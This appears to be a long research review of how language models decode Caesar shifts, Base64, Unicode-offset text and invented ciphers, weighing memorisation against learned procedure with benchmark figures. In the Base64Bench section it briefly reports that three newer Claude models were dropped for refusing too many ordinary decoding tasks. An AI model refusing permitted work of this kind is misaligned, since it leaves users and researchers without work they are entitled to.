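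When Musawi and Lu asked for the answer alone, accuracy on English phrases was 64 percent at shift 3, 11 percent at shift 6, 4 percent at shift 9 and 11 percent at shift 12, averaged over encoding and decoding. On nonsense words, accuracy was 10 percent at shift 3 and at most 2 percent at the other shifts. Most of the other models scored zero throughout.

One explanation for why language models do better at shift 3 is that this shift is common on the web. Their better results on English phrases at that shift could come from stored pairs of words and their encoded forms. Both explanations depend on taking a low score on the unfamiliar version of a task as a sign that the high score on the familiar version came from memory.

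### Does a low score show memorisation?

The inference is weaker than it looks, and much of the evidence against it comes from the same experiments. GPT-4o got only seven of the 25 nonsense messages right at shift 3, but it would have decoded nonsense as easily as English if it had memorised that shift's 26 letter pairs. English was also ahead of nonsense by 40 percentage points at shift 6 and by 36 at shift 9. Memorising whole encoded words would explain little or none of those leads, because few words encoded at those shifts exist to memorise. A better explanation is that the model uses likely language to work out uncertain letters, which probably accounts for a good part of the larger gap at shift 3 too. The phrases are also unusually easy to guess, if "good deeds bring joy" is typical.

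GPT-4o did no better on nonsense words with the common key, getting seven right at shift 3, ten at shift 6 and eight at shift 9. With 25 messages per shift, differences this small are no more than noise, but a strong effect of frequency would have been visible. The falling scores on English phrases (1.00, 0.80, 0.68) don't isolate frequency either, because the test uses only multiples of 3, and the one common key among them is also the smallest. Separating a key's frequency from its size would take a small but rare key such as rot-2, or a large but common one such as ROT13.

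Musawi and Lu also give an example that shows where one of the errors occurred. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o listed all 12 letters correctly (r, a, k, i, b, o, z, l, m, q, w, e) but then wrote "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It made the mistake when joining the letters into a word, where "ranker" is far more likely than "rakibo". The error resembles the change from "owl" to "own". A model that fails this way has carried out the shift, and its low score reflects its difficulty in writing unlikely strings.

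The letter tables support the same conclusion. Whenever GPT-4o produced a table in the required format, the table was correct, whatever the shift. Yet with that prompt it got only 2 percent of the final answers right at shift 9. The Python functions it wrote also gave the right output every time the researchers ran them, while its own answers were often wrong. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model may have memorised the tables and the code. That is possible, but it would mean that GPT-4o has learned the correct table for shift 9, a rare key, and still can't apply it reliably.

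Worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. The researchers gave GPT-4o 50 phrases with their encoded forms at the shift being tested, enough to cover the whole alphabet, and asked for only the answer. Across shifts 6, 9 and 12, it decoded 24 percent of the phrases exactly and got about 58 percent of characters wrong, slightly more than without the examples. The researchers also checked whether the models had shifted in the wrong direction, but accepting either direction as correct did not change the scores.

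The advantage of English reverses in some cases when errors are counted by character instead of by message. When GPT-4o gave only the answer at shift 6, its character error rate was 44 percent on English phrases and 39 percent on nonsense. At shift 9 the rates were 56 and 50 percent. These figures combine encoding and decoding, so they are only suggestive. But they fit the rot-10 results, where a model with a poor grasp of the key may produce a fluent sentence that is wrong almost everywhere. The model has no such sentence to drift towards when the text is nonsense.

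Other low scores come from the conditions of the test. QwQ-32B decoded no nonsense messages, largely because it kept treating answers that weren't English as suspect and ran into its 1,024-token limit. Llama 3.1 70B scored zero on everything in Musawi and Lu's test, where its weights were rounded to 4 bits to save memory. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested the same model on single seven-letter words with a prompt to reason step by step, and it got 30 percent right across all 25 shifts. In the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 98 percent with one prompt and 25 percent with another, because the second led it to give its answers in the wrong format.

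The Caesar cipher therefore guards well against one kind of contamination, in which a model recalls particular test messages, because fresh nonsense words cannot be in the training data except by accident. But there are only 25 keys, and practice with one carries over to every new message that uses it. If shift 3 is easier because it is common, contamination does give an advantage there, which the second condition was meant to prevent. A developer could also train a model on generated Caesar problems, as some researchers now do. The model would then score well because it had learned the task, and no one could tell from the benchmark whether the ability came from this training or from pre-training.

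A stronger argument for memorisation would vary only how common the key is, keeping the likelihood of the message and the difficulty of the key constant. The comparison of ROT13 with ROT12 in the 2024 version of McCoy and colleagues' paper comes closest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on ROT13, which is better evidence for an effect of frequency than the low scores on nonsense words. The result shows that practice with a key matters, but practice can produce a learned mapping as well as remembered strings.

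### Later models

The 2024 version also covers Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. All the models except Gemini 1.0 had a peak at ROT13, although Llama 3 scored near zero on shift ciphers overall. Claude 3 broke the 2023 pattern by also doing well on some rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general way of decoding, though Claude 3 still did significantly better on ROT13 than on ROT12. It is hard to see how Claude 3 could have learned the rare keys if each one had to be a separate skill, so GPT-4's strict division between three known keys and 22 unknown ones does not apply to language models in general.

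A similar contrast appears between the Caesar cipher and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y. Atbash is no harder, since it has a single fixed table, but it is less common in web text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than the larger GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, though not as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So rarity hurt some models less than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a dedicated reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning training is not the only way to overcome a cipher's rarity.

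Models also differ in which keys they favour, and web counts do not predict these differences. In the random-letter test by Cheng and colleagues, the two Gemma 3 models mostly guessed small shifts, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its guesses more widely and guessed large shifts more often. If the models simply copied web frequencies, they should all favour 1, 3 and 13. However, the test measured guesses about the key, and a model may often guess a key it cannot decode.

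The newest figures that cover all 25 shifts come from Chen and colleagues. Their paper dates from May 2026, but the most recent models in it are o3-mini and the Gemini 2.0 family, from early 2025. They used 25 seven-letter words at each shift, 625 in all, from the likeliest group in the test set of Prabhakar and colleagues, and asked the models to reason step by step. The results were:

| Model | Correct over all 25 shifts |
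|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% |

A model that could decode only rot-1, rot-3 and ROT13 would score at most 12 percent on this test, since those are three keys out of 25. GPT-4o must therefore have decoded words in at least 20 of the 25 shifts, and even Llama 3.1 70B must have decoded some in rarer keys. GPT-4's pattern in 2023 was very different, but this test is easier because the messages are single words and the models write out their steps. Likelihood still helps somewhat, because all the words come from the group that GPT-2, an older language model, rated most probable. The group includes a few non-words such as "choosed", which a model guessing ordinary English words would be unlikely to produce.

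Size alone does not explain the ranking. Larger Llama models do better than smaller ones, but GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did much better than Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights. OpenAI and Meta both trained on large amounts of web text, where the common keys are presumably the same. The difference may come from the rest of the training data, from post-training, or from how each model writes out its steps, and the test cannot separate these.

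Chen and colleagues report how much the score for each key changed when they gave the models better instructions, but not the scores themselves. Gains were larger on less common shifts. They think the new instructions helped the models handle letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. Difficulty with wrapping would be a failure of procedure, not of recall. On rot-10, GPT-4o often put the letters s and t in the wrong position in the alphabet, a mistake that recalling whole words would not explain.

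No one appears to have published a comparable test over all 25 shifts for a model released in 2026. The successes that Sweigart reported in April 2026 came from a single message in ROT13, where even GPT-3.5 sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was still less accurate on unlikely plaintexts. o3-mini's scores suggest that current reasoning models can decode likely words at nearly every key, but there are no equivalent figures for their direct answers or for nonsense text encoded with a rare shift.

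## Base64 decoding of ordinary text and random strings

An experimenter can change the key of a shift cipher to see whether practice with that key matters. Base64 has no key, so the experimenter has to change the message instead. If the message is ordinary text, a model can recall it or guess most of it. But there are about 10²³³ possible strings of 130 letters and digits, so a model that correctly decodes a random one can't have memorized or guessed it.

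*Base64Bench*, a short side project that Rich Barton-Cooper published in 2025, tests models on both ordinary text and random strings. It uses 1,700 generated texts, 50 for each of 34 types. Some types are easy, such as common words, error messages, web addresses and shell commands. Others imitate the random identifiers and keys that software uses, and the longest texts are random strings of about 3,200 characters. Each model had to encode every text into Base64 and decode it from Base64, for 3,400 answers per model.

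The models returned only the converted string, without tools or written reasoning, so the test measured direct decoding. GPT-5 was a partial exception because API users can't turn its reasoning off completely. It ran at the "minimal" setting, and Barton-Cooper saw no sign of reasoning in the logs. Three newer Claude models are missing because they refused too many tasks or their safety filters blocked them.

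The similarity score is one minus the ratio of the edit distance to the string's length. A threshold of 1.0 accepts only perfect answers, while 0.95 allows about one error per 20 characters. For encoding, the benchmark decodes the model's output and compares the result with the original. Output that isn't valid Base64 scores zero.

At the strict threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7 percent and GPT-5 65.8 percent. At the 0.95 threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 89.7 percent. These figures pool encoding with decoding and weight all 34 types equally, so they depend heavily on the mix of tasks. At least three types consist of random strings of 800 characters or more, which the models almost never converted perfectly. Without those three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exact score would be about 83 percent.

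### What random strings rule out

The most informative test used random strings of about 130 characters, the length of a typical website login token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 29 of 50 perfectly (58 percent) and encoded 21 (42 percent). Under the pure frequency account, the model's answers would drift towards real words, and a single drift anywhere in a string would make the answer wrong. So for this model and this encoding, a preference for likely text can't explain the correct answers.

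The result doesn't show that the model regroups bits, however, because there is a cheaper way to convert any string. If a, b, c and d are the numbers from 0 to 63 that stand for the four characters of a Base64 block, the three bytes of plaintext are:

```
byte 1 = 4a + floor(b / 16)
byte 2 = 16 (b mod 16) + floor(c / 4)
byte 3 = 64 (c mod 4) + d
```

Here "floor" means rounding down. For "Q2F0" the four numbers are 16, 54, 5 and 52, and the formulas give 67, 97 and 116, the codes for "Cat". Each plaintext character depends on only two neighbouring characters of the block. A model could therefore store what each pair stands for in each of the three positions, which would take at most 3 × 64², or 12,288, entries, far fewer than the 16.8 million in a complete table of blocks. Strings made only of letters and digits use just 1,798 of these entries. Ordinary web text probably repeats many of these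 pairs often enough for a model to learn them.

Tests on random strings therefore rule out recall of whole messages and whole words, but the model could still be using a small table of pairs. Such a table works much like a rule, since it can convert any message, including one that nobody has ever written. The model would still have to track each character's position within its block, because Base64 blocks are four characters long and the tokenizer's splits may not line up with them. Researchers can't tell from accuracy scores whether the network does this with a table or arithmetic, so they would have to examine its internal activity.

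Most of the models decoded better than they encoded. A simple explanation is that encoding produces more text. A string of 130 characters becomes 174 Base64 characters, not counting the padding, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58 percent of the random strings correctly. If it were equally accurate per character written in both directions, it would encode about 48 percent correctly. It encoded 42 percent, only three strings fewer. Knowledge of likely language can help a model repair a decoded sentence but not an encoded one, but this can't explain the gap on random strings.

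Language may still matter for weaker models. Barton-Cooper found that decoding beat encoding by the most in GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all smaller versions of larger models. If their conversion is less reliable, they have more to gain from guessing. But Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, encoded better than they decoded, so no single explanation covers every model.

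### Errors per character

A score of 58 percent on strings of 130 characters sounds mediocre, but it requires very high accuracy on each character. If every character has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then p¹³⁰ = 0.58, and

p = 0.58^(1/130) ≈ 0.996.

That is about one mistake in every 240 characters. For encoding, the same calculation gives 0.993, or one mistake in every 150 characters of the original string. Calculating p per block or per token would change its value but not the forecast for longer strings, because the number of blocks or tokens grows in proportion to the string's length.

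The forecast falls steeply. The first row of the table gives the measured scores, and the other rows are calculated from them, assuming errors are independent.

| Length of string | Decoded exactly | Expected in 50 tries | Encoded exactly | Expected in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 characters (measured) | 58% | 29 | 42% | 21 |
| 800 characters | 3.5% | 1.8 | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 1,700 characters | 0.08% | 0.04 | 0.001% | 0.0006 |

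The benchmark's results at these lengths are close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about 800 characters, and no model encoded a longer one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only model to decode any random string of 800 characters or more. The other models' failures are little evidence of whether they have a procedure, because even a model that decoded 20 percent of the 130-character strings should decode an 800-character string only about once in 20,000 attempts.

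A small, constant error rate produces the collapse at great length, so we don't need a special explanation such as a memory limit or a switch between methods. The zeros don't show that models lose the ability to decode Base64 beyond some fixed length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded one simulated private key of about 1,700 characters, although the forecast in the table puts the chance of that happening in 50 tries at about 4 percent. But the forecast relies on a small sample of 29 successes out of 50 at 130 characters, and the true success rate at that length could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 71 percent. At 71 percent, the chance of at least one perfect key rises to about 40 percent. Each simulated key also began with a fixed line of readable words, which left slightly less random text to decode. One perfect key is therefore not very surprising, though it is weak evidence that the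 true error rate is lower than the estimate or that errors cluster.

Errors in Base64 decoding are likely to cluster somewhat. Skipping a letter in a shift cipher loses only that letter, but skipping a character in Base64 can misalign the blocks and corrupt everything after it. "My Cat" is "TXkgQ2F0" in Base64. Without the X, the remaining characters decode to "NH", then an unprintable control code, then bytes that aren't English text. A model that loses its place once will therefore make dozens of mistakes in a row. If errors cluster this way, more long strings would be decoded perfectly than the table predicts, and the failed ones would contain many more errors.

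The results at the 0.95 threshold suggest that some errors were isolated and others bunched together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that threshold on about 3,114 of its 3,400 answers. Texts shorter than 800 characters account for at most 3,100 answers, so even if the model passed on all of them, it must have decoded at least a dozen of the very long strings with 95 percent accuracy or better. The real number is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have passed on every shorter text. Some strings that count as complete failures under exact matching were therefore almost perfect.

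If all errors were isolated, though, nearly every long string should have passed. A decoded string of 1,700 characters would have about seven mistakes, and the threshold allows 85. Yet roughly 290 answers fell short of the threshold. Some of these were probably short texts, where one wrong character is more than 5 percent of the total, and some were encoded strings that scored zero because they weren't valid Base64. In the rest, the model may well have lost track of its position in the string.

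### An accidental example

The benchmark began by accident, when Barton-Cooper asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a fictional transcript of a computer session. In the transcript, Gemini wrote a short program that converted a data record to Base64, then made up the program's output without running anything. Barton-Cooper decoded the made-up output and recovered most of the original record. The readable fields were correct except for one underscore that had become a hyphen.

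The record also held a 140-character cryptographic key, where most of the errors fell. Barton-Cooper points out that one would expect this from a model that matches patterns from its training text, because a random key is unlikely to appear there. The position of the errors within the key complicates this explanation. The first 52 characters are familiar text, a standard opening that every key of this type shares. Gemini got the first seven right but garbled most of the rest of the opening and made it three characters too short. The remaining 88 characters differ from key to key, and Gemini got 80 of them right.

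Gemini could not have memorized the Base64 form of those 88 characters unless it was copying a real key from its training data, so their accuracy suggests that it was doing some real conversion. The conversion was unreliable, with about one error in 11 characters, against one in 150 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a single case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so it may have worked out part of the string in its reasoning. The case also doesn't explain why Gemini did so badly on the familiar opening.

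### Small models

Performance in these tests depends heavily on model size. Barton-Cooper says that models with 8 billion weights are basically useless at Base64 and that the ability starts to appear at about 17 billion. The smallest model with reported success, Llama 3.1 8B, could encode some common words. Somewhat larger models were good or perfect at encoding common words and technical text, but the small models could not encode any of the more random types of text.

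Barton-Cooper takes this as a sign that small models mostly rely on memory, and there are several reasons to agree. A word encoded on its own always starts at the beginning of a block, so it has only one Base64 spelling, while a word inside a sentence can have three. Technical text also repeats many openings. For example, every web address that begins with "https:" begins with `aHR0cHM6` in Base64, a string that programmers often see. A model that had memorized a few thousand such fragments could decode a good deal of ordinary text without a general method, but it could not decode a random identifier this way.

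Length confounds the comparison between ordinary text and random strings, because common words are short and many of the random strings are long. A model that used a real decoding procedure and got each character right 90 percent of the time would decode a five-letter word correctly 59 percent of the time, a 20-character key 12 percent of the time, and a 130-character string about once in a million attempts. Its scores by type of text could look just like those of a model that had only memorised words. Comparing texts of similar length avoids this problem. Error messages and shell commands are often at least as long as a 20-character access key, so if small models decode messages and commands of that length but never the keys, length can't be the reason.

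Guessing cannot explain the successes in encoding, because knowing which words are likely in ordinary text doesn't help a model write them in Base64. Small models must therefore either remember the Base64 forms of common words or work them out by a procedure. Memory is more likely, since these models fail on random text. A better test would use random strings of five or six characters, which are short enough that a weak procedure would sometimes succeed and too unusual for a model to have memorized.

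Some supporting evidence comes from codes that models have had much less chance to memorise. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested 15 models of between 1 billion and 33 billion weights on four methods of lossless compression, which shortens data so that a program can restore it exactly. The prompts supplied the program, and the models had to work out its output without running it. Models of up to 3.8 billion weights scored near zero on all four methods, which the paper attributes to an inability to keep track of many steps. At comparable sizes, models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models did consistently better than general models. This task differs from direct decoding, and Base64 is simpler than compression. But if small models can't follow such a procedure even when given the program, they are unlikely to run one for Base64 unprompted.

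Decoding was usually easier than encoding in that study too, and the suggested reason is that a model can exploit visible regularities in the encoded string. The pattern reversed for one method, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 27.6 percent of encoding tasks and 2.3 percent of decoding tasks, because decoding this code takes delicate arithmetic with fractions. Which direction is easier depends on the work each involves, and Base64 takes about the same amount in both.

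Size doesn't fully explain the results. All three Claude models in Base64Bench, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, could encode more of the difficult random types than any other company's model, even GPT-5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is very probably much smaller than GPT-5. Haiku's training must have given it something the others lacked, such as more paired examples of text and Base64, a tokenizer better suited to encoded text, or practice on similar tasks after pre-training. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a serious gap in the evidence about where the ability comes from, since only the first two would belong to pre-training.

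### Newer models and ciphers inside Base64

The newest figures cover only short, ordinary phrases. In a control test, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three small, fast models 87 texts containing such phrases in Base64. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86, and GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. These scores are slightly better than the 82 or so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate would imply for phrases of 15 characters. But models may guess phrases that short rather than decode them, and the scoring ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models decode random text, for which the 2025 figures remain the best available.

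Putting a second cipher inside the Base64 also makes guessing harder. In 2025, Burkert tested models on a sentence that was shifted by 20 places and then encoded in Base64. The word "hello" becomes "byffi" in rot-20, and "byffi" becomes "YnlmZmk=" in Base64. A model that decodes the layers in order first gets "byffi", which is as meaningless as a random string, so it can't use its knowledge of likely English to guess the Base64 layer. That knowledge helps only once the shift is undone. Some models that could decode ordinary English from Base64 failed on the double encoding, while GPT-5 passed without reasoning.

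The failures are hard to interpret because rot-20 is a rare key. A model that decoded Base64 perfectly but had never learned to shift letters by 20 places would fail in the same way as a model that only guessed at Base64. Giving each model the rot-20 sentence without the Base64 layer, and separately asking it to decode only the Base64 layer, would show which step went wrong.

GPT-5's pass is stronger evidence because it required both steps, and one of them used a key with few examples on the web. But each model had only one sentence to decode, so a model that solves 5 percent of such problems could pass by luck, and one that solves 95 percent could fail. With a whole group of models tested, at least one such result would not be unusual.

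## Ciphers that are rare or absent on the web

Few people write in rot-20, but many web pages explain how a shift cipher works, so a model could have learned a rule that covers it. Ciphers that hardly appear on the web are a better test, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may fail on such a cipher because it has no general procedure, because the tokenizer splits the ciphertext awkwardly, or because nobody could solve it without a computer.

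### English in Byzantine musical notation

Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, gives each character a number. The letter a is 97, b is 98, and the list covers the world's writing systems, with numbers above a million. Adding the same offset to the number of every character in a message makes a kind of shift cipher that never wraps around to the start of the alphabet.

The blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a shift cipher. The prompt asked for only the decoded message and did not give the offset, so the model had to find the offset and undo it without written steps. It could decode small offsets and did worse as they grew. The test used only six messages per offset, so individual scores are rough. Still, the decline is what we would expect if the model learned from practice, because people who use shift ciphers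 mostly use small shifts. But decoding was nearly perfect at one very large offset, 118,784, which turns English letters into symbols for Byzantine church music.

The post's author tried that offset because Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, had reported that many models can read English in this and other obscure parts of Unicode. Erziev tested 14 models on up to 4,342 encodings, each of which adds a different multiple of 256 to the letters. The message was always "say abracadabra". Each model saw it once alone and once after the English word "decipher", and passed if its reply contained a word within three edits of "abracadabra". These are the results for some of the models:

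| Model | Encodings tried | Passed, no hint | Passed, with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 | 277 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 | 29 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

The web is unlikely to contain enough English in hundreds of obscure encodings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have learned each one separately, so the model probably decodes many of them with a single mechanism. That mechanism is far from general, because the model still failed on 70 percent of the encodings when given the hint.

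The test phrase makes the counts less certain, because "abracadabra" has the same letter in five of its 11 places and a model could recognise that pattern without knowing the offset. But Erziev tried each prompt only once, so some failures may be due to chance, and Erziev regards the counts as a lower bound. The blog post's six different messages are better evidence against guessing, but they cover only one encoding.

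### Neighbouring symbols, neighbouring tokens

Erziev and the blog post both look to the tokenizer for an explanation. Computers usually store Unicode text in a format called UTF-8, which uses one byte for a basic English character and two to four bytes for any other. The musical symbols that stand for English letters take four bytes each:

```
letter   Unicode number of symbol   bytes in UTF-8
a        118,881                    240  157  129  161
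b        118,882                    240  157  129  162
c        118,883                    240  157  129  163
z        118,906                    240  157  129  186
```

Only the last byte changes, and it goes up by one with each letter. Many tokenizers keep this pattern. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) explains that byte-level tokenizers, such as those of Llama 3 and OLMo, can split any character outside basic English across several tokens. In o200k, a public OpenAI tokenizer, each symbol becomes three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third token's ID goes up by one with each letter, except at m.

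A model could therefore ignore the two repeated tokens and treat the third as the letter. Erziev compares this to reading "a!b!r!a!c!a!d!a", where the exclamation marks are filler, but calls the idea pure speculation and doubts that tokenization alone is enough. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the idea on Claude, because the company doesn't publish its tokenizer. Consecutive token numbers would also help only if the model had learned internal representations that reflect their order, because it doesn't process the numbers themselves.

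The layout of UTF-8 gives a more concrete reason why a single mapping could serve many encodings. The last byte holds the final six bits of a character's number, plus 128. Adding a multiple of 64 to a letter's number doesn't change those six bits, so the last byte is always the letter's number plus 64. The last byte of an encoded "a" is 161 in Byzantine notation and in every other encoding that Erziev tried. A model that learned to read 161 as "a" in one part of Unicode could do the same in the others.

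Erziev's second experiment moved the bits that identify the letter from the last byte of each character to the front. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then succeeded on only 0.9 percent of the encodings. The successful encoding that Erziev describes multiplies each letter's number by 256. The same thing happens by accident when text is stored in two-byte units and a program reads the bytes of each unit in the wrong order, so that encoding may well occur on real web pages.

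In the blog post's tests, decoding failed when the offset was one or two larger than 118,784, although the last byte still rises by one with each letter. A procedure that found the offset and subtracted it would have still worked, so Claude seems to have learned something closer to a stored table of bytes and letters than to a rule. GPT-4o, however, kept some of its ability when the offset was one larger, so it may rely partly on the regular spacing of the bytes.

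The shared last byte also can't explain why most of Erziev's encodings fail. Some of the failures may occur because tokenizers represent common characters as single tokens, which hides the last byte. Erziev stresses how differently the models behave, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 173 encodings that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. But the two models also share 128 successes, when chance would give about 12, so whatever makes an encoding readable is partly the same for both.

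It is also unclear why a model would learn this correspondence in pre-training. The blog post's author could not think of a common source for it. One small source may be the emoji flag of England, which spells "gbeng" in invisible characters offset by 917,504, another multiple of 256. More broadly, models may learn how bytes work from ordinary text in other scripts. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 355 million weights on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its general text prediction settled after 2.1 billion tokens, but it needed 4.2 billion to produce valid byte sequences reliably, and it did worse on rare characters than on common ones. Next-token prediction can therefore teach byte structure as a separate skill, with no cipher in the data. But that skill concerns writing valid characters, and whether it helps a model read musical notation as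 English is still a guess.

### Substitutions learned from the prompt

Experimenters can also create a cipher that cannot be in the training text by choosing the key at random. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this with whole tokens instead of letters in *ICL CIPHERS*. They gave models worked examples, such as product reviews labelled positive or negative, and replaced some tokens in the reviews with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, every "school" might become "apple". In the irreversible version, each "school" became a different random token, so there was no consistent substitution to learn. If a model does better on the reversible version, Fang and colleagues count the difference as learning from the prompt.

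They took care to keep other differences small. Each token swapped places only with tokens about as common in Wikipedia, because models handle common words better. The worked examples also included, as far as possible, the tokens that the test question needed. With 20 worked examples, the reversible cipher changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Task | Share of tokens swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
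|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon review sentiment | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average gain is about three points. The largest in the study, 10.1 points, came from Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews with 50 worked examples. Some of the small gains mean little because the models could barely do the task. OLMo chose the right ending in HellaSwag 26 percent of the time, and random guessing among the four options would be right 25 percent of the time.

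These four models had been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned, which makes the study unusually relevant to where the ability comes from. Pre-training alone produced a small gain, and the gain was about the same in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and in the 70-billion-weight version. Larger size and instruction tuning made the models more accurate on both kinds of text but no better at exploiting the cipher.

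It is less certain that the models were deciphering anything. If every "love" becomes "today", then "today" turns up mostly in positive reviews, and a model can learn that association without learning that "today" stands for "love". The irreversible cipher destroys the association too, so the comparison can't show whether the models deciphered the text or only learned such associations. Learned associations would explain why the gains are steadiest on the sentiment tasks, but not Qwen's 9.5-point gain on HellaSwag. Fang and colleagues also looked at the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. After several examples, the model came to predict the stand-in where the original word belonged, which suggests that it had learned at least some pairs. However, no model had to write out the plaintext, so the study doesn't measure decoding accuracy.

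### Old ciphers and invented ones

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, asked for the plaintext itself and scored exact matches. They encrypted 262 short texts, such as a sentence with a person's birth date and passport number, using nine ciphers. The texts average 134 characters. The prompt contained three plaintexts with their ciphertexts but did not name the cipher, so the models had to infer the rule and then apply it. Here are the percentages for four of the 18 models:

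| Cipher | What it does | GPT-4o (Aug. 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Shifts each letter 13 places | 38 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 3 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| Polybius | Gives each letter's row and column in a grid | 0 | 73 | 44 | 79 |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts that a keyword sets | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 25 | 64 | 11 | 15 |
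| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters | 2 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| WordShift | Rotates the letters within each word | 8 | 39 | 8 | 30 |
| ParityShift | Changes characters according to whether their number is odd or even | 1 | 58 | 13 | 12 |
| DualAvgCode | Expands letters into pairs, after an OpenAI puzzle | 0 | 5 | 24 | 50 |

Li and colleagues designed the last three ciphers themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 percent on ParityShift is probably the best evidence in the benchmark for a general ability. The model had at most three examples of a cipher that is rare or absent on the web, and it still decoded most of the texts without error. It did better there than GPT-4o did on ROT13, so practice with a particular cipher can't fully explain the scores. The 50 percent o1 scored on DualAvgCode is weaker evidence, because the cipher imitates the puzzle OpenAI used to present o1, in which two letters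 stand for the one halfway between them.

The frequency account fits GPT-4o much better. GPT-4o decoded 38 percent of the texts in ROT13 but only 3 percent in the rarer Atbash. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 55 percent in ROT13 and 1 percent in Atbash. By contrast, o1 did better on Atbash than on ROT13.

SwapPairs is difficult for a different reason. It swaps each pair of adjacent characters, so "Peter was" becomes "ePet raws". The rule is simple, but only o1 scored above 7 percent. The model has to put every character, including spaces, in its exact place, while its tokens hide the individual characters. Low scores reflect that difficulty more than a lack of exposure to the cipher.

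The Vigenère cipher is hard for casual codebreakers because the shift changes from one letter to the next. But a patient person could work out the keyword by hand from the prompt's examples, by subtracting each plaintext letter from its ciphertext letter. The models' failure therefore shows a real limitation in finding and carrying out a long calculation, but a model could still have a sound procedure for simpler ciphers.

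Overall scores were low partly because models had to identify the cipher. When Li and colleagues named the cipher in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 percentage points and o1-mini 14.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5.3. Most models also did worse on longer texts. o1 fell from 47.6 percent on texts of about 70 characters to 34.4 percent on texts of about 182, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by less than a point. If Claude's failures had come mainly from scattered errors on individual letters, its score should have fallen much more on the longer texts. It seems instead to have failed mainly when it couldn't work out the cipher.

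Every model still did better when the text was predictable. Li and colleagues noticed that models often wrote a synonym of the right word. A synonym has the same meaning but different letters, so the model must have recovered enough of the text to understand it and then reworded it. They also added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts, and scores on these fell from 59 to 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24 to 6 percent for o1-mini.

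### Ciphertext that takes more tokens

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* also measures how much each cipher increases a text's token count. An encoded word is rarely in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into many short pieces. The benchmark applies nine ciphers to the same 501 texts and counts the tokens with a GPT-4 tokenizer. The table shows this increase and the share of exact decodings when the prompt included one example of each cipher.

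| Cipher | Tokens, relative to plaintext | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift 3) | 2.5× | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Atbash | 2.4× | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Morse code | 6.9× | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Bacon | 7.9× | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
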